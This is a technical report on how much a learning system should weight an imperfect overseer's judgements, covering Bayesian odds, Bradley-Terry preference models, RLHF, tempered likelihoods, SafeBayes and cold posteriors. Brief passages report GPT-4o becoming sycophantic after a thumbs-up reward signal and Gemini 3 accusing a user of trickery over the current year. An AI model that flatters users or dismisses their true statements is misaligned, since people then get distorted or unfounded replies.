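# How much a learning system should trust an imperfect overseer's signal

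## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Machine-learning systems that learn from feedback are trained on other people's judgements, such as whether an answer is right or which of two replies is better. Some of those judgements are mistaken. A system that adopts them all will learn the mistakes too, but it will lose much of the correct guidance if it discounts them heavily. Designers therefore have to decide, openly or by default, how much each judgement should change the system. The *overseer* is the person, group or model whose judgements are used in training. The *learner* is the system that updates its beliefs or behaviour from them.

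### An answer key with errors

Mathematics is a clean case because an answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. When the set came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though humans had yet to check the flags. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

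Epoch AI uses these problems for testing, so they harmed no learner. But a developer could have trained a learner on them, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the key. Suppose the learner works out an answer of 17 to a problem for which the key gives 19. If the key is wrong and training shifts the learner's answer to 19 anyway, the learner picks up the error and whatever bad reasoning leads to it. If the key is right and the learner stays at 17 because its designers told it to discount the key, it misses a useful correction.

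*Over-trust* means treating the signal as more reliable than it is, so that the learner takes on its errors. *Under-trust* means treating it as less reliable than it is, so that the learner ignores correct guidance. Both words compare an assumed reliability with the real one. They don't describe single outcomes: a learner with perfectly set trust will still follow a wrong key now and then, or reject a right one. A designer who relied on the 2024 figure would have assumed an accuracy of 95% for a key whose real accuracy may have been nearer 58%. (Epoch AI's 42% counts errors of any kind, so the answers themselves may have been somewhat better than that.)

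Under-trust also occurs outside training. Google trained its Gemini 3 model on data that ended in 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model during early testing that the year was 2025, its replies denied this and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The denials stopped once the model had access to the internet. Until then, Karpathy's true statement had carried too little weight against training data that all pointed to 2024 or earlier.

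### Bayes' rule in odds form

Saying that a learner trusts too much requires some standard for how much a judgement ought to count. Bayes' rule supplies one. The learner begins with a degree of belief in each hypothesis, its *prior*. Then a signal arrives. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the signal that the learner observed, or in other words how unsurprising that signal would be if the hypothesis were true. Prior and likelihood together fix the *posterior*, the degree of belief after the signal. With two rival hypotheses, A and B, the arithmetic is easiest in odds:

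posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

For yes-or-no judgements, the likelihoods depend only on the *assumed accuracy*, c, which is the probability in the learner's model that a given judgement is correct. The overseer names A with probability c if A is true and with probability 1 − c if B is true. Each judgement for A therefore multiplies the odds of A by c/(1 − c), and each judgement for B divides them by the same factor.

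In the answer key example, suppose the learner's own working favours 17 over the key's 19 by 4 to 1, and no other answer is possible. At c = 0.95, the key multiplies the odds of 19 by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds are then 4.75 to 1 in favour of 19, and the learner should switch. At c = 0.58, the factor is only 0.58/0.42 ≈ 1.38. The odds still favour 17 by about 2.9 to 1, and the learner should keep its own answer.

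Repeated judgements widen the difference greatly. Suppose the learner starts out favouring B by 4 to 1, and the overseer then gives ten independent judgements, seven for A and three for B. The three for B cancel three of those for A, and the remaining four multiply the odds of A by (c/(1 − c))^4.

| Assumed accuracy c | Factor from the ten judgements | Posterior odds of A to B | Probability of A |
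|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 5.06 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 256 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.9 | 6,561 | 1,640 to 1 | 99.94% |

Every row uses the same prior and the same ten judgements, so the results differ only because the learner assumes a different value of c. A learner that assumes 0.9 ends up almost certain of A, while one that assumes 0.6 is close to indifferent. The odds are even when c is about 0.59.

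Only the margin enters the formula, so a vote of seven to three counts exactly as much as four to none or 52 to 48. A person who heard that a panel had split 52 to 48 would start to doubt that its members were right nine times in ten. A learner with c fixed at 0.9 cannot, because it can revise its belief about A and B but not its belief about the overseer. Even a split of seven to three is a little surprising at c = 0.9, since three or more errors in ten judgements should happen only about 7% of the time. At c = 1 that split is impossible under either hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

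*Misspecification* means that the learner's model of how the signal arises is wrong. A wrong value of c is the mildest form. Assuming that judgements are independent when they are not is worse. If ten annotators all took their verdict from the same web page, their ten matching votes should count as one, which at c = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9. The formula for independent votes multiplies them by 9^10, about 3.5 billion. Statisticians have a blunt remedy for models they only partly trust. They raise the likelihood to a power below 1 (a *tempered likelihood*), which weakens all the evidence at once.

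### Choices between options

Overseers seldom pronounce on a hypothesis directly. Mostly they choose: this reply over that one, this path for the robot over another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, read nearly every kind of feedback this way, down to switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice against letting it carry on. They use a model that psychologists and economists had long used for human decisions:

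P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The reward is a number for how good the overseer considers an option, which the learner is trying to infer. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives a probability. The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how consistently the overseer picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the overseer never errs in the limit as β goes to infinity.

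With just two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of first − reward of second)))

For a given β, the probability that the overseer picks the better option depends only on the gap between the two rewards. For a gap of 1, an overseer with β = 0.1 picks the better option 52.5% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives one derivation of the exponential formula behind these figures. It assumes that people perceive the worth of each option with some random error added and choose whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the choice probabilities match the formula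 exactly.

β does the same work as c, since c/(1 − c) equals exp(β × gap). An accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a β × gap of about 2.2, and an accuracy of 0.6 to about 0.4. What β adds is that accuracy now varies with the question, so that near-ties are almost coin flips and lopsided comparisons are safe.

Jeon and colleagues also describe the extreme case, in which β is infinite and the learner treats a choice as a hard constraint, discarding every reward function that ranks the chosen option below an alternative. This is the limit of over-trust. If the overseer makes a single mistake, the learner may discard the true reward function, and a Bayesian learner cannot recover a hypothesis from later evidence once its probability is zero.

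Many papers omit β from the formula. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting β to 1. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### How human feedback trains a language model

Developers start with a model already trained to continue text, mostly from the web. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps. First, people compare pairs of the model's replies. Second, developers train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives any reply a score, typically by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Third, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes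 high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by the *KL coefficient*, λ. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a shorter method as newly popular for language models. It skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

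Neither route requires anyone to state how accurate the annotators are, but the Bradley-Terry formula contains an assumption about it. Casper and colleagues argue that the standard reward model is doubly misspecified because a reward function fits even one person's values poorly, and a single reward function cannot represent many people whose values differ.

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

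A grader whose finger slips on one judgement in ten makes *random errors*, meaning errors that nothing about a response, other than whether it is right, helps to predict. Taking the majority of many independent judgements corrects for random errors, even frequent ones. For example, if each judgement has an accuracy of 0.6, the majority among 101 is right about 98% of the time. The errors in the Bradley-Terry model are a borderline case, since they become more common as the two rewards get closer but don't depend on any other feature of the responses.

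A *systematic error* depends on some property of the question or the response. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that people judging language models tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Adding a hundred annotators with the same leaning would only make a learner more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI encountered this type of error in April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery, and it withdrew the update within days.

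Accuracy is hard to measure when nobody has the right answers, so researchers tend to report agreement between annotators instead. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The comparisons were hard because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each query. *TaP* (2025) found agreement close to 80% among human annotators on 300 pairs of replies. Both figures are in or near the range of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected from studies published from 2020 to 2022.

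People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent when their preference was strong (73.9%) than when it was slight (58.6%). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

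Converting the agreement rate into a value for c requires assumptions about how experts err. If every pair has a right answer and the experts err at random and independently, two of them agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 71.4% agreement implies a c of about 0.83. In the example of the ten judgements, this would give odds of roughly 130 to 1 for A. But experts who share a bias can agree and both be wrong, in which case 0.83 is too high. Some disagreement is also not due to error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts in the study by Lv and colleagues reached 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, where tastes presumably differ more.

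The labels collected by Lv and colleagues may well contain much more that a learner could use than the rate of disagreement suggests. They call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels and attribute most of the remaining error of their own scoring system, which reached 65.7%, to ambiguous pairs, but this does not follow. Each label is the majority vote of three experts. If errors are random and c = 0.83, a scorer that always chose the better report would match those votes about 92% of the time. If instead a pair divides experts 70 to 30 purely by taste, two experts agree 58% of the time, while a scorer that always picks the more popular report agrees with a given expert 70% of the time.

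## Weakening the evidence: tempered likelihoods and safe Bayesian inference

A designer may suspect that an overseer is less reliable than the learner's model assumes, yet not know enough to write down a better model. Tempering is a way to act on the suspicion anyway. The learner keeps its model and raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

p_η(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × p(x | θ)^η

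Here θ stands for a hypothesis and x for all the judgements so far. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior regardless of the judgements. Statisticians often call η the *learning rate*, which is unrelated to the step size of the same name in neural network training. In odds form, η is an exponent on the likelihood ratio, so ten judgements at η = 0.25 count as much as two and a half at η = 1.

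In the example of the ten judgements, a learner that initially favoured B by 4 to 1 and assumed c = 0.9 multiplied the odds of A by 6,561. At η = 0.25, the factor is 6,561^0.25 = 9. The odds of A are then 2.25 to 1, so its probability is 69% instead of 99.94%.

With two hypotheses and yes-or-no judgements, tempering is equivalent to lowering c. Each judgement now multiplies the odds by 9^0.25 ≈ 1.73, the factor for an assumed accuracy of 0.63. A designer who knew the overseer's real accuracy could calculate η by dividing ln(c/(1 − c)) at the real accuracy by its value at the assumed accuracy. If the overseer is right 70% of the time and the learner assumes 90%, η should be about 0.39. But that designer could simply correct c, so tempering is more useful when the fault lies elsewhere in the model.

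### Copies of one judgement

The clearest case for an η below 1 is duplication. Suppose one annotator judges an answer and nine others copy the verdict. A learner that takes the ten verdicts for independent ones uses the likelihood p(x₁ | θ)^10, where x₁ is the first verdict. The correct likelihood is the probability of the first verdict times the probability of each copy given the first, and since a copy is certain to match, every one of those later factors is 1. That leaves p(x₁ | θ), and tempering recovers it:

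(p(x₁ | θ)^10)^0.1 = p(x₁ | θ)

So η = 0.1 is exactly right for any prior, assumed accuracy or number of hypotheses. It also holds for any number of independent verdicts, as long as each appears ten times.

Tempering with a single exponent η fails when some verdicts have more copies than others, because it shrinks all the evidence evenly and can't single out the duplicates. Suppose nine annotators share one verdict for A, while a tenth works alone and says B. The real evidence is one judgement on each side, which cancels out. But the learner counts a margin of eight for A, and any η above zero leaves some of that margin in place.

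Dependence between judgements is usually partial. When survey statisticians average n measurements with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they treat them as carrying as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By that rule, η should be 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For ten judgements with a correlation of one third, this gives 0.25, the value used above. The rule is only approximate for verdicts.

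In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) infer which sense of a word such as "bank" a text uses from the words around it. Their model treats those words as independent given the sense, period and genre, though grammar and topic obviously make them dependent. Modelling that dependence realistically seemed infeasible, so they tempered the likelihood of the cruder model.

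### Confidence in the nearest hypothesis

One might expect a wrong model to leave the learner confused, with its belief spread over many hypotheses. Usually the reverse happens. After n judgements, the log odds of θ₁ to θ₂ are the log prior odds plus a sum of n terms, one for each judgement, of the form log p(xᵢ | θ₁) − log p(xᵢ | θ₂). If the judgements come independently from some real process p\*, the average of these terms settles down to

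KL(p\* ‖ θ₂) − KL(p\* ‖ θ₁)

KL(p\* ‖ θ) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log p\*(x) − log p(x | θ). It measures how much more surprising the data are to someone who believes θ than to someone who knows the real process. It is zero only if θ describes that process perfectly.

The log odds in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence therefore grow in proportion to n, and the odds grow exponentially. The growth rate depends only on the gap between the two divergences, not on their size. With enough data, a hypothesis at a divergence of 5.0 beats a rival at 5.1 as decisively as a true hypothesis, at a divergence of 0, beats one at 0.1. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, call this a classical example of Bayesian misspecification, in which the posterior converges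 on a single value even if that value describes reality poorly.

A learner can become confident even when its hypotheses are equally far from the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the learner believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head in excess of the tails multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4. A hundred tosses of a fair coin will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time, and a margin of ten gives odds of 4^10, about a million to one. The equivalent case for judgements is an overseer who guesses at random and a learner with c = 0.8. The learner will often be almost certain of an answer that was determined by chance.

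At any single moment, this learner would probably appear to have a settled belief. The problem is visible only over time, as the lead passes back and forth between the two hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner expects its posterior to settle quickly. Frequent reversals are therefore evidence that the model is wrong, and their method for choosing η uses this evidence.

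### A regression experiment

In the coin example, both hypotheses were bad. Grünwald and van Ommen also wanted to know whether a learner could miss a good hypothesis among its options. They simulated data with up to 50 input variables, of which only the first four affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The learner chose among, and averaged over, models that used the first p variables, for every p from 0 to 50. Every model assumed the same amount of random noise at each data point.

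That assumption was false. For each data point, the simulation tossed a fair coin. On heads it produced an "easy" point, with every input and the outcome exactly zero. On tails it drew random inputs and added noise with variance 1/20. The easy points lay exactly on the line the learner was meant to find. The best model, with four variables, was among the candidates.

Ordinary Bayesian updating did badly. Over 30 runs, the posterior moved to models with far too many variables, and its squared prediction error was around three times the best achievable up to a sample size of about 100. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 candidate variables than with 50. In a control experiment with equal noise at every point, ordinary updating performed very well, and the extra variables did no harm.

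Bayes' rule favored the overcomplicated models because of how well they predicted in combination. The posterior's prediction is a mixture of many models, and a mixture can fit data better than any of its members. Here the overcomplicated models together predicted very confidently at the easy points, which made up half the data. The likelihood gained there outweighed the likelihood lost by predicting the wrong averages elsewhere. By about the 90th data point, the mixture had outperformed the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e^−30, or about 1 in 10 trillion, under the learner's own assumptions.

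A learner that assumes a grader is equally reliable on all questions faces a similar problem if the grader never errs on easy questions but often errs on hard ones. This is only an analogy, since the experiment used simulated data and no graders. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to be "evil" and that nobody knows how often real data cause this failure. When they let the easy points vary slightly instead of fixing them at zero, the effect was smaller but persisted.

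### How SafeBayes sets η

An η of about 0.4 cured the problem in this experiment. To find such a value without knowing the truth, Grünwald and van Ommen used an algorithm called SafeBayes, which Grünwald had proposed in 2012. It works as follows:

1. List some candidate values of η. In the main experiment there were 25 of them, running from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each data point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points only.
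3. Score that posterior on the new point. Every hypothesis has a log loss, −log p(xᵢ | θ), which is large if the hypothesis gave the point a low probability. The score is the average of these losses, weighted by the posterior.
4. Add up the scores over all the points and choose the η with the smallest total. If there is a tie, take the largest of the tied values.

The crucial step is step 3, where SafeBayes averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses. The usual Bayesian score first averages the *probabilities* that the hypotheses give to the new point and then takes the log. If the learner from the earlier example is undecided between a coin with 20% heads and one with 80%, and the next toss is heads, the averaged probability is 0.5. The usual score is therefore a loss of 1 bit, the same as for someone who knew that the coin was fair. SafeBayes averages the separate losses of 0.32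 and 2.32 bits and gets 1.32. Under the usual score, the mixture gets credit for a good prediction that neither hypothesis makes. This credit misled the learner in the regression, and SafeBayes removes it. The two scores agree when the posterior has settled on hypotheses that make the same predictions, so a large accumulated gap between them is a sign of the bad kind of misspecification.

For the same reason, fitting η by the usual Bayesian score doesn't work. Grünwald and van Ommen tried it and got values close to 1 and predictions as bad as before. Putting a prior on η and updating it along with everything else doesn't work either. Tempering turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.84 at η = 0.25 and into 1 at η = 0. If the learner treated these numbers as real probabilities of yes-or-no judgements, η = 0 would always seem to explain the data best, even though it means ignoring them.

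SafeBayes chose an η close to 0.4 on most runs. It then needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as a learner with a correct model, which is expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the control experiment, where there was no problem to correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating. Under two conditions, an averaged version of the posterior provably converges on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence. No hypothesis can make an outcome more than some fixed number of times as likely as another hypothesis does, and the prior must give enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis. The regression models break the first condition, so the evidence that SafeBayes works for them is experimental.

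SafeBayes does not measure how far to trust an overseer. Take a learner with even starting odds and c = 0.8, and an overseer who is actually right 60% of the time. Well-calibrated odds would require an η of about 0.29. But the score in step 3 is a plain weighted average, so it improves steadily as the true hypothesis gains probability, with no extra penalty for being certain and wrong. The leading hypothesis is more often than not the true one, so giving it more probability lowers the expected loss, and η = 1 scores best on average. SafeBayes protects a learner from settling on bad hypotheses when a better one is available, but the learner can still be overconfident about which of two hypotheses is right.

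### Other rules for choosing η

A designer who wants accurate uncertainty estimates can tune η for that directly. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared four rules for choosing η by their *coverage*, which is how often a region meant to contain the right value 95% of the time actually does. One rule was SafeBayes. Holmes and Walker's rule sets η so that the learner's expected information gain matches what it would be under a correct model. The rule by Lyddon and colleagues matches the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from reweighted data. Syring and Martin's rule resamples the data many times and adjusts η until the 95% regions contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples.

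One of their examples was a linear regression in which the model assumed constant noise, though the noise depended strongly on one of the inputs. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated data sets with the most severe violation of that assumption.

| Rule | η, 100 points | Coverage, 100 points | η, 400 points | Coverage, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
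| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Syring and Martin's rule had the best coverage, as expected, since it is designed for that. At 100 data points, the four rules gave values of η that differed by a factor of more than four, but their estimates had the same average squared error because their posteriors had nearly the same centre and differed in width. All four did reasonably well with milder violations. They also did reasonably well when the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed, except for the rule by Lyddon and colleagues, which tended to set η too high.

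The best η also depends on whether the learner is meant to predict new data or estimate a parameter. Thomas and Corander give an example in which a model assumes that data scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the real figure is about 3. They chose η by how well the tempered posterior predicted new data, and with 1,000 data points the best value was about one millionth. This leaves the learner so unsure of the mean that its uncertainty makes up for the missing scatter, and its predictions come out right. But the learner then greatly overstates its uncertainty about the mean, which 1,000 points determine to within about 0.1. For a normal model with the wrong spread, Wu and Martin give the η that yields correct coverage as the assumed variance divided by the real one. Here that is about 0.0011, more than a thousand times the value tuned for prediction.

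Thomas and Corander also check the result by training a classifier to distinguish real data from data generated by the tempered model. If the classifier can't, the model is probably adequate, though a different classifier might still detect a difference. When they drew the real data from a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution, the classifier could distinguish the two even at the best η, so no amount of tempering would make the model match the data.

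SafeBayes is also slow, because it needs a new posterior for every data point and every candidate η, and a single fit of the word-sense model could take hours. Zafar and Nicholls therefore tried posterior predictive checks, which need only one fit for each η. They simulated new data sets from each tempered posterior and compared how well the model fitted the simulated and the real data. An overfitted model fits the real data too closely, and the fit loosens as η falls. They lowered η in steps of 0.1 and kept the lowest value at which a test at the 10% level still accepted the real data as typical. They developed the rule on three ancient Greek words and then tested it on English ones, including "bank", "mouse" and "bug". In every case, it predicted word senses better than ordinary updating did. They call the work exploratory and say that examples where the rule fails are easy to construct.

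Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, used held-out data to form a posterior for η, which also measures the uncertainty in η. Scoring each held-out point separately suits prediction, while scoring them all jointly suits estimation of the model's parameters. Drawing on work by McLatchie and colleagues, they note a weakness in separate scoring. With enough training data, the posterior for the model's parameters narrows to the same point at every η, so held-out predictions hardly depend on η and contain little information about which value to use.

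A more basic difficulty for a learner with an overseer is that all these rules test η against more data from the same source. Held-out judgements from a biased overseer have the same bias, so a good score means that the learner predicts the overseer well, possibly because it has adopted the overseer's mistakes.

### When a higher η predicts better

Research on Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of a single setting, found that the evidence deserved more weight than the model gave it, unlike in the cases so far. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that a standard image-recognition network predicted worse under the Bayesian posterior than after ordinary training, and that sharpening the posterior improved its predictions considerably. Researchers call this the *cold posterior effect*.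 They write the exponent as 1/T, where T is a temperature, so a cold posterior (T below 1) corresponds to an η above 1. The KL coefficient in fine-tuning acts as a similar temperature. A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to this power, but with the usual bell-shaped priors, that amounts to tempering the likelihood and narrowing the prior, as Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*.

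Aitchison explains the effect as the opposite of the copied verdict, with several judgements recorded as one label. Some well-known image collections included an image only if several people agreed on its label, because the builders wanted clear examples. Suppose that S people label each image independently, and the collection keeps only the images on which they all agree. Each image then has a single label in the data set, but the probability that all S people chose it is p(y | θ)^S. A learner that counts the label as one judgement gives it too little weight, and the right exponent is close to S. With two hypotheses and c = 0.9, a unanimous verdict from three people should multiply the odds by 729, not 9.

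Three of Aitchison's tests support this account:

- On galaxy images that about 50 volunteers each had labelled, the cold posterior effect was much stronger for the images with the most agreement than for a random selection, though the random selection showed some of it too.
- On a set of everyday images, the effect was strong with one label per image and almost vanished when the learner received all of the roughly 50 labels that people had given.
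- When Aitchison added random errors to the labels, the effect disappeared and then reversed.

Preference data can have the same property. If the experts in the study by Lv and colleagues err at random, a learner that treated a three-person majority vote as a single expert's opinion would need an η of about 1.6 to weight the vote correctly.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reach a similar diagnosis by examining the prior. They argue that the usual priors imply far more label noise than clean academic data sets contain. If labelling the same images again would add almost no information, the first labels deserve more weight than those priors allow, which means, in this report's terms, that the network trusts its labels too little.

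Researchers disagree about whether the effect is real and whether it has to do with labels. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and could even hurt. It attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Later work, however, found the effect even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. The effect could also come from approximation, since nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested this on three image data sets without augmentation, using several approximation methods and four families of priors. The effect varied greatly with the method but little with the prior, and it was pronounced in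 methods that treat each weight of the network as independent of the others. Those methods can overstate the uncertainty of predictions, and a higher η compensates for this.

Zhang (2024) proves in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the training data too loosely. This condition fits all the causes above. The regression learner of Grünwald and van Ommen was overfitting and needed an η below 1, so the two lines of research don't contradict each other. But underfitting can come from a poor approximation as easily as from assuming too much noise in the labels, so a developer who finds that η = 5 predicts best can't conclude from this alone that the annotators are better than expected.

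### What a fixed η cannot repair

Tempering multiplies the log-likelihood by η, so the log odds of two hypotheses grow at η times the difference between their KL divergences. A positive η can't change the sign of that difference, so the learner arrives at the same hypothesis as it would without tempering, but needs 1/η times as much data. Zafar and Nicholls also note that this form of tempering changes only how fast the posterior concentrates.

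Suppose that A is true, but the overseer is biased and names B in 60% of judgements, perhaps because B sounds more confident. The learner starts out favouring A by 4 to 1 and assumes c = 0.9. At η = 1, it will typically be 99% sure of B after about 14 judgements. At η = 0.25, that takes about 54. The delay helps if someone discovers the bias in the meantime, or if there are only 20 judgements to learn from, but it makes no practical difference when there are thousands.

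A second experiment by Wu and Martin shows the same thing with estimates. They used a model with the wrong curve to estimate how large an improvement in a medical measurement must be before patients feel better. In the most severe case, with 100 patients, intervals meant to contain the right threshold 95% of the time did so 73% to 75% of the time, depending on the rule for η. With 400 patients, they did so 23% to 29% of the time. More data made the learner wrong more often because the intervals shrank by about half while the estimates stayed off target. Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood, dropping the curve and scoring each possible threshold by the number of patients it misclassified. With this change and η set by Syring and Martin's rule, the intervals contained the right threshold about 96% of the time at every sample size.

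If no better likelihood is available, η can fall as the data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2019) derived such a rule by changing the question that the likelihood answers. They don't ask how probable the observed data are under a hypothesis. They ask how probable it is that data from the hypothesis would come *close* to the observed data, which allows for a model that is only roughly right. For a suitable measure of closeness, the resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a tempered one with

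η = α/(α + n)

where n is the number of data points and α expresses how closely the designer expects the model to match reality. The total weight of the evidence is n × α/(α + n), which approaches α but never reaches it. With α = 10, a million judgements count for slightly less than ten.

This limits the damage from a systematic error. In the example of the overseer who names B 60% of the time, the evidence for B can typically multiply the odds by no more than 9^2 = 81. The learner's odds on the wrong answer level off at about 20 to 1, whereas with a fixed η they would grow without limit. The cap also applies to correct guidance. If B were true and the overseer simply made random errors 40% of the time, a thousand judgements would be enough to establish B beyond reasonable doubt, but the same cap would still apply. The learner sees 60% for B in both cases, so no rule that sets η from these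 judgements alone can distinguish them.

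## How much the starting beliefs decide

Any weight that a learner takes away from the overseer's judgements goes to its prior. With two hypotheses and a tempered likelihood, the arithmetic is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

Lowering η or c shrinks only the last term. A designer who discounts the overseer therefore relies more on the prior, and should check how much the conclusions depend on that prior.

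### Trying out other priors

The direct way to check how much the prior affects the answer is to repeat the calculation with several priors and report the range of results. James Berger and other statisticians developed this idea into *robust Bayesian analysis* in the 1980s and 1990s. The analyst describes a class of reasonable priors and calls a conclusion robust if it holds for all of them.

The table applies this to the ten judgements, seven for A and three for B. Each entry is the resulting probability of A.

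| Prior odds of B to A | c = 0.5 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 84% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 56% | 88% | 99.94% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 34% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 99.7% |

At c = 0.9, the prior hardly matters. At c = 0.7, it matters a good deal, but A stays ahead throughout. At c = 0.6, the verdict switches to B once the prior odds for B exceed about 5 to 1. A designer who lowers c from 0.9 to 0.6 out of caution therefore has to justify the choice of prior, because it can now change the verdict.

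The judgements don't bring the four priors closer together in odds. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 in every column. Strong evidence makes the odds in all four rows so extreme that this difference rarely matters, though it still can when the stakes are high. At c = 0.9, the chance that A is false is about 1 in 6,600 in the top row and 1 in 330 in the bottom row.

A designer who has a preferred prior but some doubts about it can use *ε-contamination*. The class then contains every mixture of the preferred prior, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. Here ε is a share of belief, not the flip rate of labels. Suppose the preferred prior gives A a probability of 20% and the designer sets ε to 10%. The prior probability of A then lies between 18% and 28%. After the ten judgements, the posterior probability lies between 87% and 92% at c = 0.7, and between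 53% and 66% at c = 0.6.

With many hypotheses, this class can be too broad. Some contaminations could raise a hypothesis's prior probability from one in a million to 10%, so almost any hypothesis that the judgements favour becomes a possible conclusion. Analysts therefore often restrict the contaminating distributions to plausible shapes, such as those with a single peak.

### Scaling the prior and the evidence

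Few published Bayesian analyses include checks of this kind. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose one that software can run with little effort from the user. It raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, does the same to the likelihood (which is tempering), and measures how far the posterior moves each time.

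With prior odds of 4 to 1 for B and c = 0.7, the probability of A is 88%. Powers further from 1 than the method normally uses make the pattern easier to see:

| | Power 0.5 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the prior | 94% | 88% | 65% |
| Scaling the likelihood | 58% | 88% | 99.5% |

Changing the prior and changing the likelihood both affect the result, in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues treat this as a sign of *prior-data conflict*, in which the prior and the data disagree and neither dominates. The data dominate when only the likelihood matters, and they are too weak to settle the question when the prior matters and the likelihood hardly does. Their example of weak data is a researcher who expects a rare event in 1 case out of 1,000 and finds none in 100 cases.

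The check takes little computation because it doesn't require fitting the model again. Bayesian software usually represents the posterior by thousands of sampled values of θ. Weighting each value by p(θ)^(a − 1) gives an estimate of the posterior with the prior p(θ) raised to the power a.

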